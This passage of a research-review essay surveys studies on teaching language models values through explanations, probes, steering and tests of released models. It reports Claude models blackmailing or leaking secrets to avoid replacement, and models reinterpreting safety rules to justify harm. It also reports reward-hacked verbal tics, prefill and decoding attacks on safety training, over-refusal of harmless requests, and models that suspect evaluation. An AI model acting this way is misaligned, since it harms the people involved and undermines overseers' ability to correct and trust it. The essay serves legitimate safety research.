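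Skipping the step of revising the prompts made no clear difference, but skipping the final rewrite removed most of the benefit. The second result is surprising because Claude could already see the constitution when it wrote the earlier answers. The rewrite may have supplied better reasons, sounder advice or a more consistent character, but removing it doesn't show which of these mattered.

Some of the improvement in Claude's conduct had nothing to do with reasons. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, Kutasov and colleagues varied the system prompts and added descriptions of software tools the model did not need, and its conduct on the tests improved somewhat faster. Variety seems to help by itself, and thoughtful answers to thousands of different dilemmas may be more varied than brief refusals.

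### One set of cheese preferences, two sets of values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether an explanation can determine which of several possible rules a model learns from the same examples. They added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that trains the model on documents about its specification, a written account of how it should behave and why. The documents take forms such as internal memos, research reports and blog posts.

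In Li and colleagues' simplest experiment, the fine-tuning examples expressed preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable things, American things, or the taste. Li and colleagues wrote one specification that explained the preferences by affordability and another by attachment to America. They trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese examples.

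The first copy then preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese examples were identical, so the difference must come from the documents.

Copies trained on the documents showed the values less often when they received general training in following instructions instead of the cheese examples. The examples therefore seem to have strengthened values that the documents had introduced. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and mentioning the two together was not enough.

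An older experiment with much simpler programs had a similar result. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, trained agents in a simulated room to pick the odd one out of several objects. During training, the right object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could succeed by using any of the three. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and another a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour. Others also learned to produce explanations that mentioned only one feature, and they chose by that feature more than 85% of the time.

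These agents were never told to use the explanations and didn't need any explanations during the test. Learning to produce them changed which features guided the agents' choices, a fairly clear case of training on a display affecting something beyond the display. However, choosing an object by its texture is very different from acting on a moral principle.

### Explanations and resistance to being replaced

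Li and colleagues then applied the method to misconduct by AI agents. The model worked as a company's email agent, discovered that the company might replace it, and could prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The specification explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

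After training the model on the documents, Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on short conversations in which the assistant followed the specification. They trained other copies on conversations alone for comparison. The stronger of these baselines included the assistant's written reasoning and followed part of a method called deliberative alignment.

| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
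|---|---|---|
| None added | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Training on documents alone had much less effect than training on both documents and conversations. A model trained on the documents and then on conversations without written reasoning could still behave better than one trained only on conversations with reasoning.

The advantage of adding the documents shrank as the number of conversations grew. Li and colleagues varied that number from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Without the documents, Qwen3-32B eventually did about as well from conversations that included reasoning, but it needed about ten times as many of them. Its misconduct approached zero both with and without the documents, so this model may not have needed a separate explanation once it had enough worked examples.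 But by then the test was too easy to reveal any remaining difference, and each point in the comparison came from a single training run.

The documents also gave the combined method more training text, and that text dealt with the temptation in the test. A fairer test of explanation keeps the amount of training constant. Li and colleagues did this with three specifications that shared five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many detailed subrules and was as long as the second.

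Both longer versions of the rules, one with subrules and one with explanations, reduced misconduct. The explanations were better at preventing what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. For example, a model may argue that a rule against irreversible actions forbids its own deletion. In Qwen2.5-32B, policy misuse fell from 20% with the bare rules to 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations. In Qwen3-32B, the corresponding rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

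### Tests by other groups

Researchers elsewhere have had mixed results with related methods. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AI systems behave well. A second copy was trained on the same number of documents about AI systems that behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three were then trained to reason through mathematics, programming and similar problems.

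On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In ordinary chat, the copy that had read about good conduct and the one that had read about bad conduct did about equally well, and slightly better than the third. In tests with agents, all three did about the same. The documents included the fictional systems' reasons for their choices, so reading about reasons is evidently not always enough. But the documents did not explain the model's own specification, and the copies were not then trained on examples of good conduct. Li and colleagues had found that documents had much less effect without such examples.

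A team at Google DeepMind adapted both of Anthropic's methods to Gemini 3 Flash. Training on chat examples somewhat improved the model's conduct in all four tests of unfamiliar situations, such as having to resist a user who keeps pressing a delusion. Adding documents helped in most of the tests, but only after many weeks of failed attempts that often damaged the model's abilities.

The team trained one of its early models on examples of asking for clarification when a question was vague. The model then asked for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?" Each example was sensible, but too many showed the same behaviour. According to the team, if nearly every example has the form "in this situation, do this", the model can fit them by doing it in every situation.

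*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) makes the most direct comparison from outside the large developers. Kim and Kim fine-tuned four small models on 1,024 general examples and 256 responses to harmful requests. A response to a harmful request typically opens with a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then gives reasons. They varied these parts and tested whether the models could tell harmful requests from harmless ones that sound similar, such as how to blow up a balloon. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless ones.

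| Responses to harmful requests in training | Harmless questions answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 48% and 44% | 3% and 2% |
| Refusal, then reasons | 39% and 41% | 2% and 2% |
| One of 15 different refusals, then reasons | 55% and 55% | 2% and 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% and 46% | 2% and 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% and 60% | 2% and 6% |
| Reasons only, naming the harmful act | 80% and 72% | 4% and 5% |

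Adding reasons after a stock refusal didn't help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Removing the refusal produced the large improvement, and a friendly opening unrelated to safety hurt performance almost as much as the refusal did. The model may have attached the fixed phrase to words such as "blow up", much as Sadasivan's small models learned a style instead of the facts. Reasons that named the harmful act worked better than vague ones, which is some evidence that their content matters, though they also made the model slightly less safe. Developers who add explanations to their examples may therefore gain little if they keep a fixed phrase in front of them.

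### Reasons are displays too

An explanation in a training example gives the model more text to copy, so a model might learn to recite ethical reasons, as other models learned to announce checks.

Recitation alone can't account for the lower rates of misconduct, because the tests measured what the models did. A model that wrote about privacy and then sent the threat would still have failed. But reciting an argument against blackmail could make a model less likely to commit it on that occasion, even without a lasting disposition against it, much as the word "Wait" helped Tsui's models correct planted errors. In one published response after the advice training, Claude considers five options, including blackmail, before accepting its shutdown. If the written argument prevents the misconduct, a demand for immediate action might bring the old behaviour back, as a request for brevity undid the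 abstention that Moon had trained.

Some evidence also suggests that written reasons often have little influence on what a model does. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that a model's decision to refuse or comply is already largely settled when its reasoning begins. If that is true of Claude, the training may have changed the decision directly. Its written reasons would then be a poor guide to why it behaved well, though the better conduct could still be stable.

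Kutasov and colleagues argue that their models did more than memorise. In a related experiment, they trained models on different amounts of text about Claude's constitution, including blog posts, academic papers and fiction. The models that recalled the constitution best also answered open-ended questions about values more in line with it, and blackmailed people less often.

These correlations are weak evidence that the models had internalised what they recalled, because more training could have improved each of the three results separately. Other findings show that better recall does not always come with better conduct. Kutasov and colleagues mention that reinforcement learning improved factual recall without improving scores on the open-ended questions, and Google DeepMind's first models trained on documents could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation.

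Good answers to open-ended questions are also poor evidence of how a model will act. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models or model settings to predict their own behaviour in nine sets of tests, such as how often they would give in to a user who disputed a correct answer. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their actual behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, but it was just as high, at 0.28, when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. The predictions seem to reflect roughly how AI assistants behave in general, with little information specific to each model.

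Kutasov and colleagues report the strongest hint that Claude had learned about a character without fully adopting it. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think. The difference remained after further training on good answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 showed it too. Kutasov and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with the Claude persona.

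This gap is also in what models say about themselves, so Blandfort and Pawar's results are a reason not to read too much into it. A difference in conduct is stronger evidence. Before any of the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research in a test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. At least some of its good conduct therefore depended on the name, which should not happen if the conduct came from a general disposition.

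Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used better tests of internalisation in *Believe It or Not*. They trained models on documents that asserted false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, and then checked whether the models used those facts in other tasks and defended them when challenged. A model with the false belief about cakes would apply it when writing software for an oven. Models kept most of the false beliefs even after being warned that their training had included something false. The beliefs they dropped mainly contradicted basic knowledge. One model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified the law as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

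Training on documents can therefore teach a model to do more than recite facts, at least when the facts are plausible. But a model could firmly believe that Claude values honesty without being honest itself, just as the children Hartshorne and May studied could know that cheating was wrong and still cheat.

The cheese experiment is better evidence that reasons affect what a model learns, because the explanation changed the model's preferences about things that weren't in the cheese examples. But it measured the model's stated preferences, and neither value required the model to give anything up. A similar experiment on misconduct could keep the assistant's good actions the same and change only its reasons. One model would learn to refuse to blackmail someone because blackmail wrongs the victim, and another because the victim might report it. If models learn the reasons as well as the actions,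 the second should be more likely to blackmail someone who could never report it.

### The developer's part in the evidence

Kutasov and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and has publicly committed to explaining values rather than only listing rules. Li and Wichers did their research in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and their three co-authors also worked on *Teaching Claude Why*, so the two studies are not independent. But Li and colleagues used other companies' models and released their code, which makes their results easier to check.

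Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge several limits:

- Their methods don't replace good reinforcement learning, and may not prevent cheating if the rewards encourage it.
- Their tests cover a finite set of situations, so a perfect score doesn't rule out serious misconduct elsewhere.
- They ran most experiments on small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence on how the methods will work as models become more capable.
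- They don't fully understand why the methods work.
- Other developers may get different results from different models and training systems.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it did little to counteract what the model had learned. Li and colleagues did not test their method under reinforcement learning and studied only one kind of misconduct.

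A reader of *Model Spec Midtraining* also worried that a model which already understands its situation might treat the documents as a description of what its developers want to see and decide to "play along for now". One of the researchers replied that models are normally trained on the documents before they learn that they are assistants. In the misconduct tests, however, the researchers used models already trained as assistants, because they wanted to know whether the method would work on finished products. The large falls in misconduct therefore occurred in the kind of model the reader was worried about.

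## Measurements inside the model

Most of the evidence so far comes from what models write. With an open model, researchers can also examine the calculations that produce the text and check whether a display such as "I am not sure" corresponds to any uncertainty in those calculations.

### Activations, probes and steering

A language model processes text through a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. The activations change with the text, while the weights stay fixed after training. If a model represents doubt, its activations should reflect that, even when its output expresses no doubt.

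A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Researchers record the activations for labelled examples, such as right and wrong answers, and fit a rule that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a layer had only two activations and the rule was "twice the first minus the second". An answer with activations of 3 and 1 would score 5, and one with activations of 1 and 4 would score −2, so the probe would rate the first answer as more likely to be right. Researchers often grade a probe by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

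A good probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Steering* tests for use. Researchers average the activations over examples that have some property, subtract the average over examples that lack it, and call the difference a direction. They then add it while the model is writing:

new activations = old activations + *α* × direction

A positive *α* strengthens the property and a negative one weakens it. If the model's behaviour changes accordingly, the direction affects that behaviour, at least on the prompts tested.

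The two tests can give different results. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model of 3 million weights on a version of Countdown in which it could return to an earlier step. By the end of a solution, probes predicted whether the final answer would be right with a score of about 0.94. But none of the directions they found, using three methods, consistently improved the model's answers when used for steering. Perhaps the model represents that a solution has gone wrong but not which move would fix it. The steering method may also be at fault, since *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works poorly when the examples used to find a direction point different ways.

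### Reflection before and after reasoning training

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (June 2025) asked in *From Emergence to Control* whether reasoning training creates self-reflection or only makes it more frequent. They compared a small pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned for reasoning. They counted a solution as reflective if it contained a word such as "wait", "recheck" or "reconsider". On 500 maths problems, the pretrained model wrote reflective solutions 0.6% of the time and the reasoning model almost always.

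The researchers then gave the pretrained model the beginnings of the reasoning model's solutions, cut off just before a word such as "wait". It now reflected in 18.6% of cases. In both models, the activations just before a reflective word also differed from those at similar points where no reflection followed. So the tendency existed, at least weakly, before the reasoning training. That figure may be too high, though, because a pretrained model continues text in the style it is given, and these beginnings came from a model that reflects very often.

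Zhu and colleagues computed a direction from the difference in activations and steered several models along it. For comparison, they made the models continue by adding "wait" to the end of short responses. The table shows accuracy on the maths problems and average response length in tokens.

| Model | Unchanged | "Wait" added | Steered towards reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.8% (1,294) | 46.0% (3,986) | 56.8% (2,671) |
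| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0% (1,613) | 40.1% (3,771) | 57.7% (2,887) |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 84.1% (4,755) | 85.5% (10,122) | 87.4% (9,458) |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 92.7% (3,585) | 93.1% (7,111) | 93.5% (8,959) |

Steering the largest DeepSeek model away from reflection shortened its responses by about a third and lowered its accuracy only to 91.2%.

The direction evidently does more than produce the word "wait", since adding the word barely helped Qwen and hurt Llama. But it is unclear whether more reflection meant better correction, because Zhu and colleagues counted words and final answers, not repaired errors. Steering acted on the whole solution, so the gain may have come from better first answers. Better first answers accounted for most of the gain when Kang and colleagues trained models on longer solutions. On graduate-level science questions, steering tripled the length of Qwen2.5 7B's responses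 while its accuracy fell from 16.2% to 14.8%. Settling the question would require recording each model's first answer under steering and counting how many wrong ones it later fixed.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines correction more directly, in cases where steering pushed a model off topic and the model returned to the subject unprompted. It measures *features*, which are patterns that an automatic method finds in the activations and that each tend to respond to one kind of content. Features linked to self-correction were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in ordinary responses, so the activity rose before the model wrote any correction. But the ordinary responses contained nothing to correct, so the features may respond to off-topic text whether or not a correction follows.

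### Hedged wording and "I don't know"

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, studied uncertainty with very short stories. For example, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, but not the white one. The right answer is that it *might* be in the blue box. If the story also rules out the red box, then it *is* in the blue box.

The model, Qwen3-4B, was always appropriately certain when the story settled the question. When the story left the question open, the model was wrongly certain in 14% of cases if it answered in a sentence, 27% if "I don't know" was an allowed answer, and 80% if it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

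Mazzaccara and colleagues found 20 features that were more active in the uncertain stories and pushed the model towards words such as "might". They strengthened these features in the 34 stories where the model had wrongly written "is" or "did". At two and a half times the normal strength, 32 of the 34 answers became suitably hedged. Switching the features off in stories the model had answered correctly removed the hedging altogether, whereas switching off 20 random features did not.

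They then tripled the strength of the same features in the version with the "I don't know" option, which turned 30 of the 82 wrong answers into "I don't know". The researchers had picked the features for their effect on "might" and "could", so a mechanism that only produced those words should not have changed these answers. The features also corrected some answers in Chinese and Italian. This is good evidence that the hedged wording is linked to an internal state more general than a habit of using certain words.

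The link is only partial, because 52 of the 82 answers did not become "I don't know" and only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings dropped below the maximum. Mazzaccara and colleagues also strengthened the features only where the model had been too confident, so a change that made it hedge about everything would have produced equally good results there. On another set of questions, however, the effect was stronger for improbable actions than for probable ones, so it was not completely indiscriminate. Finally, the model needs only the story about boxes to recognise that a question is open, which is different from recognising a gap in its own knowledge.

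In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions testing factual knowledge and let it abstain. Steering the model towards low confidence made it abstain on 66.5% of questions, and steering it towards high confidence reduced this to 7.0%. But they built the steering direction by contrasting cases where the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with cases where the preference was weak, so the direction may partly represent a tendency to answer rather than confidence.

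Their accuracy figures also suggest that the abstentions were not very selective. The model was right on 59.2% of the questions it answered under low-confidence steering and 53.7% under high-confidence steering, when it answered more questions. If steering did not change which answers it favoured, it would have been right on about 51% of the extra questions, so about half of the abstentions on those questions withheld a right answer.

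### What a model says about its confidence

A model may have useful information about its own accuracy without expressing it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports that a probe on the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B gave scores that correlated at 0.80 with how often the model answered a question correctly. A second probe found a direction for the confidence the model stated. The two probes' directions had a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite).

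Miao and Ungar could therefore change the stated confidence separately. Steering raised Mistral 7B's average confidence about maths problems from 23.1% to 99.0% while the model was only rating its confidence, not solving the problems. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes similar evidence, with probes scoring 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was little better than chance. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces the inflated confidence of two models to a small set of components.

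Training can apparently bring the two closer together. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on the confidence *p* that the model states:

- 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer
- −*p*² for a wrong answer

If a model outputs confidence *p* and is right with probability *q*, its average reward is 2*pq* − *p*², which is highest when *p* equals *q*. A model that is right 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.49 if it outputs 70% and 0.40 if it outputs 100%.

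This training reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.383 to 0.049. In a separate comparison, Guo and colleagues also trained models to copy suitable confidence labels. The share of wrong answers given with more than 50% confidence fell from 88.5% to between 7% and 9%, but accuracy also fell, from 24.5% to between 21% and 22.4%. With the reward, the share fell to 3.2% and accuracy rose to 27.4%.

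The reward barely changed the overall arrangement of the activations at the point where the model states its confidence. Guo and colleagues infer that the reward taught the model to make better use of a signal it already had. That fits Miao and Ungar's results, though a measure of overall arrangement could miss a small change with a large effect. Training the model to insert an uncertainty marker in the middle of its reasoning changed the later layers much more.

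### How a probe can mislead

After fine-tuning failed to improve small models' conduct, Sadasivan left the model unchanged and read its activations instead, planning to add a hedge whenever a probe indicated that an answer was probably wrong. Sadasivan trained the probe on activations at the last token of Gemma 4 E2B's answers to 100 questions about French cooking. The probe scored 0.683 on held-out answers from the same set, which was high enough for Sadasivan to go ahead with the plan.

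Sadasivan then tested the probe on 193 fresh prompts from the same field, written by a different model. Its score fell to 0.516, close to chance. Probes for four dispositions, including checking one's work and hedging appropriately, scored between 0.44 and 0.52 on the fresh prompts. Results for a second model were no better.

A probe will use anything that separates its labelled examples. Suppose the model answered questions about sauces correctly more often than questions about pastry. A probe that detected sauces would predict correct answers fairly well, even on held-out questions from the same set, but it would fail on a new set with harder questions about sauces. Sadasivan suspects that the probes picked up topic, length or category. The two sets did differ, since Gemma answered 58% of the original questions correctly but only 28.5% of the fresh ones.

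Sadasivan concludes that the last token mostly reflects that the model has finished a long, confident answer about cooking. That is plausible for such small models, but the signal may be elsewhere in the response or in a form that a simple probe can't detect. Miao and Ungar found a signal for accuracy in larger models. Their result would be more convincing if it also held for independently written questions.

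Probes for deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) have the same difficulty. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) found that probes trained on one dataset often worked poorly on another. The paper's five sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and probes transferred well within a group but badly between them. So one word for a trait may refer to more than one internal state. Restricting the probes to a few directions that separate characters such as a flatterer and a blunt adviser improved transfer in most cases.

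### Persona vectors

This use of characters owes much to *persona vectors*, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025. The method starts from a plain-language description of a trait. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the researchers prompted a model to show the trait and then to suppress it, and compared the activations. They did this for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). The vectors predicted how narrow fine-tuning would shift a model's personality, and steering could increase or reduce the shift. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, adds that developers can use the vectors to monitor a model's character without retraining it.

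Persona vectors may explain how fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model hostile in conversation. *Where is the Mind?* hypothesizes that fine-tuning moves the activations along a single direction, which brings out a wide range of behaviour that the model could already produce. Later work has applied the idea to the model's default persona. Zhao and colleagues used average activations to measure how far each prompt moved a model from that persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default persona to its own direction and reports that a model can drift away from it in some kinds of ordinary conversation. A trait that depends on the default persona might therefore weaken during a long exchange.

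Steering a persona changes a model's actions as well as its words, but the two don't always change in the same way. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-7B an imaginary $100 to share with another player. It gave away $15 on average without steering, and up to $55 when steered towards altruism. In a game about trusting a player who had betrayed it, steering towards forgiveness made the model sound more forgiving but send less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence and recommended small, cautious payments, and another language model rated these responses as highly forgiving.

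Unlike counting phrases, steering can show that a display is tied to an internal state. But researchers derive the steering direction from a particular set of prompts and see its effects only in the situations they test. In Sun and Zhang's experiment, the vector for forgiveness came from written responses about second chances, and nothing in the activations indicated that it would make the model less generous in a game.

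### Safety training and the first few words

Internal measurements can also show where in a response training has its effect. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the next-token probabilities of chat models with those of their pretrained base models on harmful responses. The probabilities differed most at the first few tokens and much less after that.

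The opening words of a response strongly affected whether the rest was harmful. A pretrained Llama 2 model with no safety training gave harmful responses to 68.6% of harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues made its response begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. The safety-trained version normally refused all of these requests, but when they supplied the first ten tokens of a harmful response, it continued with harmful content in 51.5% of cases.

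Ordinary training does little to train a model beyond the opening of a refusal. People rarely write example refusals that begin with harmful instructions and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely reaches the later text that would lose it reward. Qi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the chat model on 256 artificial examples, many of which began harmfully and then switched to a refusal. After this, when given ten harmful tokens to start from, the model continued harmfully in only 2.9% of cases.

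Planted errors had failed to teach models to correct their own mistakes, so this recovery might also have worked only on planted openings. Qi and colleagues also tried changing the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, which can lead it into a harmful response without a planted opening. The success rate of that attack fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. Stopping and refusing may be easier to learn than repairing a calculation.

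Later training methods also affect text further into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard training on preferred and rejected responses with a version that proceeds in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one between the 20th and 100th tokens.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn at different points in harmful responses and probed the model's activations there. The further the response had gone, the more clearly the probe detected that it was harmful, although the same information was much harder to read from the text the model was generating. A model can therefore have a clear internal sign that a response is harmful and still keep writing it.

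## Tests of released models

Most of the experiments so far used small models or specially trained copies. The models that companies release are usually larger and have gone through every stage of training, so testing them shows what happens to a trained habit when a model also receives a great deal of other training. They also have so many users that someone is likely to notice habits no researcher would have thought to test for.

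Developers change many things between releases. If a new model behaves better than the last one, the reason could be better examples, different rewards, a larger model or something the developer never mentioned. Tests of released models can therefore show whether a trained habit is narrow or widespread, but they seldom show why.

### Successive Claude models on the blackmail test

Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time when an employee was about to shut it down. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, it might have been a side effect of training in other skills, or the safety training might have left a gap.

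Kutasov and colleagues favour a gap in safety training as the explanation for the Claude 4 models' misconduct. Nearly all of the safety examples Anthropic used to train these models were ordinary chats in which the model had no software tools. The researchers think that a model acting alone with a company's email fell back on what it had learned from its pretraining text, which includes science fiction about dangerous AI. In their experiments, further reinforcement learning improved the model's conduct, which would be surprising if the rewards had caused the problem. If they are right, the Claude 4 models had a habit of good conduct in conversation that did not extend to independent work.

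Anthropic then trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented scenarios that resembled the blackmail test, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations far from those scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. By the time Anthropic trained those later models, it had stopped using such scenarios and had broadened its safety training in other ways. Opus 4.5 scored zero on blackmail, so the blackmail test alone would have made it and Sonnet 4.5 look equally safe.

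The difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 suggests that Sonnet learned to behave well in one kind of situation, while Opus acquired something more general. This is weak evidence by itself, because Opus is Anthropic's larger line of models and the company also improved its data and rewards in several other ways at the same time. Controlled experiments make the broader training a more credible explanation, because training on advice to users improved Claude's conduct more widely than training on imitations of the test did.

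Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on imitations of a test is risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer overall. Publishing a test may have a similar effect. Their experiments used models that finished pretraining before Anthropic publicly described the blackmail scenario, so descriptions of it could not have been in the pretraining data. Later models may have been trained on such descriptions, and a score of zero is less reassuring if a model recognises the scenario.

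### Caution about causes

The Claude comparison involves different models, whereas *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) gave the same models the same evidence in two contexts. It tested whether two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7), OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro would avoid claiming that one thing caused another when the evidence showed only that the two occurred together.

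Okumura wrote six scenarios about companies that adopt generative AI, each with a flaw that ruled out a causal conclusion. In a made-up example of this kind, teams that use an AI assistant finish more projects, but the most productive teams may have been the first to try it. One version of the prompt invited academic scrutiny of the evidence, and the other asked for practical advice. Each model responded 60 times to each version, for 480 responses in all.

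To count as cautious, a response had to acknowledge that the evidence could not establish a cause, name a specific problem such as a missing control group, and suggest a way to investigate further. The models met this standard in 91.7% to 100% of academic responses but only 6.7% to 18.3% of practical ones.

When the practical prompt called for a concrete recommendation or a justification, only 1 of 200 responses was cautious. The overall rates imply that more than half of the other 40 practical responses were cautious. So a business setting alone doesn't seem to be enough to remove the caution, which probably disappears when the request is for something that caution would get in the way of.

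Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their practical advice "from the perspective of causal relationships". Caution returned in 71.4% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The models could evidently identify the problem but did not do so when someone wanted a plan. Similarly, the students remembered the fortress story but needed a hint to apply it to the tumour. Okumura's request was a strong hint, since it named the kind of problem to look for.

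The results are good evidence that these models lack a stable disposition to be cautious about causal claims. They are weaker evidence that the models can judge when caution is appropriate, because caution was the right response in all six scenarios, and a model that doubted every causal claim would have scored perfectly. Adding scenarios with sound evidence, such as a large randomised trial, would show whether the academic prompt and the request to reconsider produce good judgement or only more doubt.

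Okumura suggests that developers' emphasis on helpfulness suppresses the caution. That is plausible, since users tend to prefer a clear recommendation to a list of reasons for doubt. But the study did not compare models with different training, so it can't establish that helpfulness training is responsible.

### OpenAI's goblins

Okumura's models failed to carry a useful habit from one context to another. OpenAI had the opposite problem with a useless one. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and how the company traced the habit to a single optional personality. (This case prompted Zhao and colleagues to train models to mention goblins in their experiments on personas.)

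After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and the company checked for verbal tics. It found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became even more common and OpenAI noticed that they were concentrated in responses from the "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose this personality, and its system prompt called for playful language and enthusiasm for science and critical thinking. It accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

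OpenAI had trained this personality with a special reward meant to encourage a playful, curious character. In 76.2% of the datasets the company examined, the reward tended to score responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other responses to the same problems. Mentioning a goblin was therefore one easy way to earn the reward.

This explains why the Nerdy personality talked about goblins, but the habit also appeared without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward never applied. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions with and without the prompt during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. To use invented figures, the rate might rise from 2% to 4% with the prompt and from 0.02% to 0.04% without it. The habit could therefore spread to every context and still be far more common under the Nerdy prompt.

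Supervised fine-tuning was a second route to the habit. Developers often reuse a model's own responses as fine-tuning examples, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A model trained to copy such examples learns the habit directly, even if the examples have nothing to do with the Nerdy personality. A trait that seems to have generalised in a released model may therefore have already been in its training data.

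OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to its programming tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

The case confirms that small experiments on personas describe something that happens in real products.

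### When the model suspects a test

Users came across the goblins in ordinary conversations, but most evidence about honesty and safety comes from deliberate tests, which are less informative if the model detects signs of a test. Hartshorne and May could measure children's honesty because the children thought nobody was watching.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this without believing it, and a model that does believe it might still behave as usual. But Anthropic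 acknowledges that the model's frequent suspicion makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Anthropic has also looked for signs that a model's suspicion of being tested affects what it does. Its investigators examined the model's internal activity during automated audits, and a second model judged whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the second model found such an influence in 43% of the audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the choices changed. A model might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks the situation isn't real.

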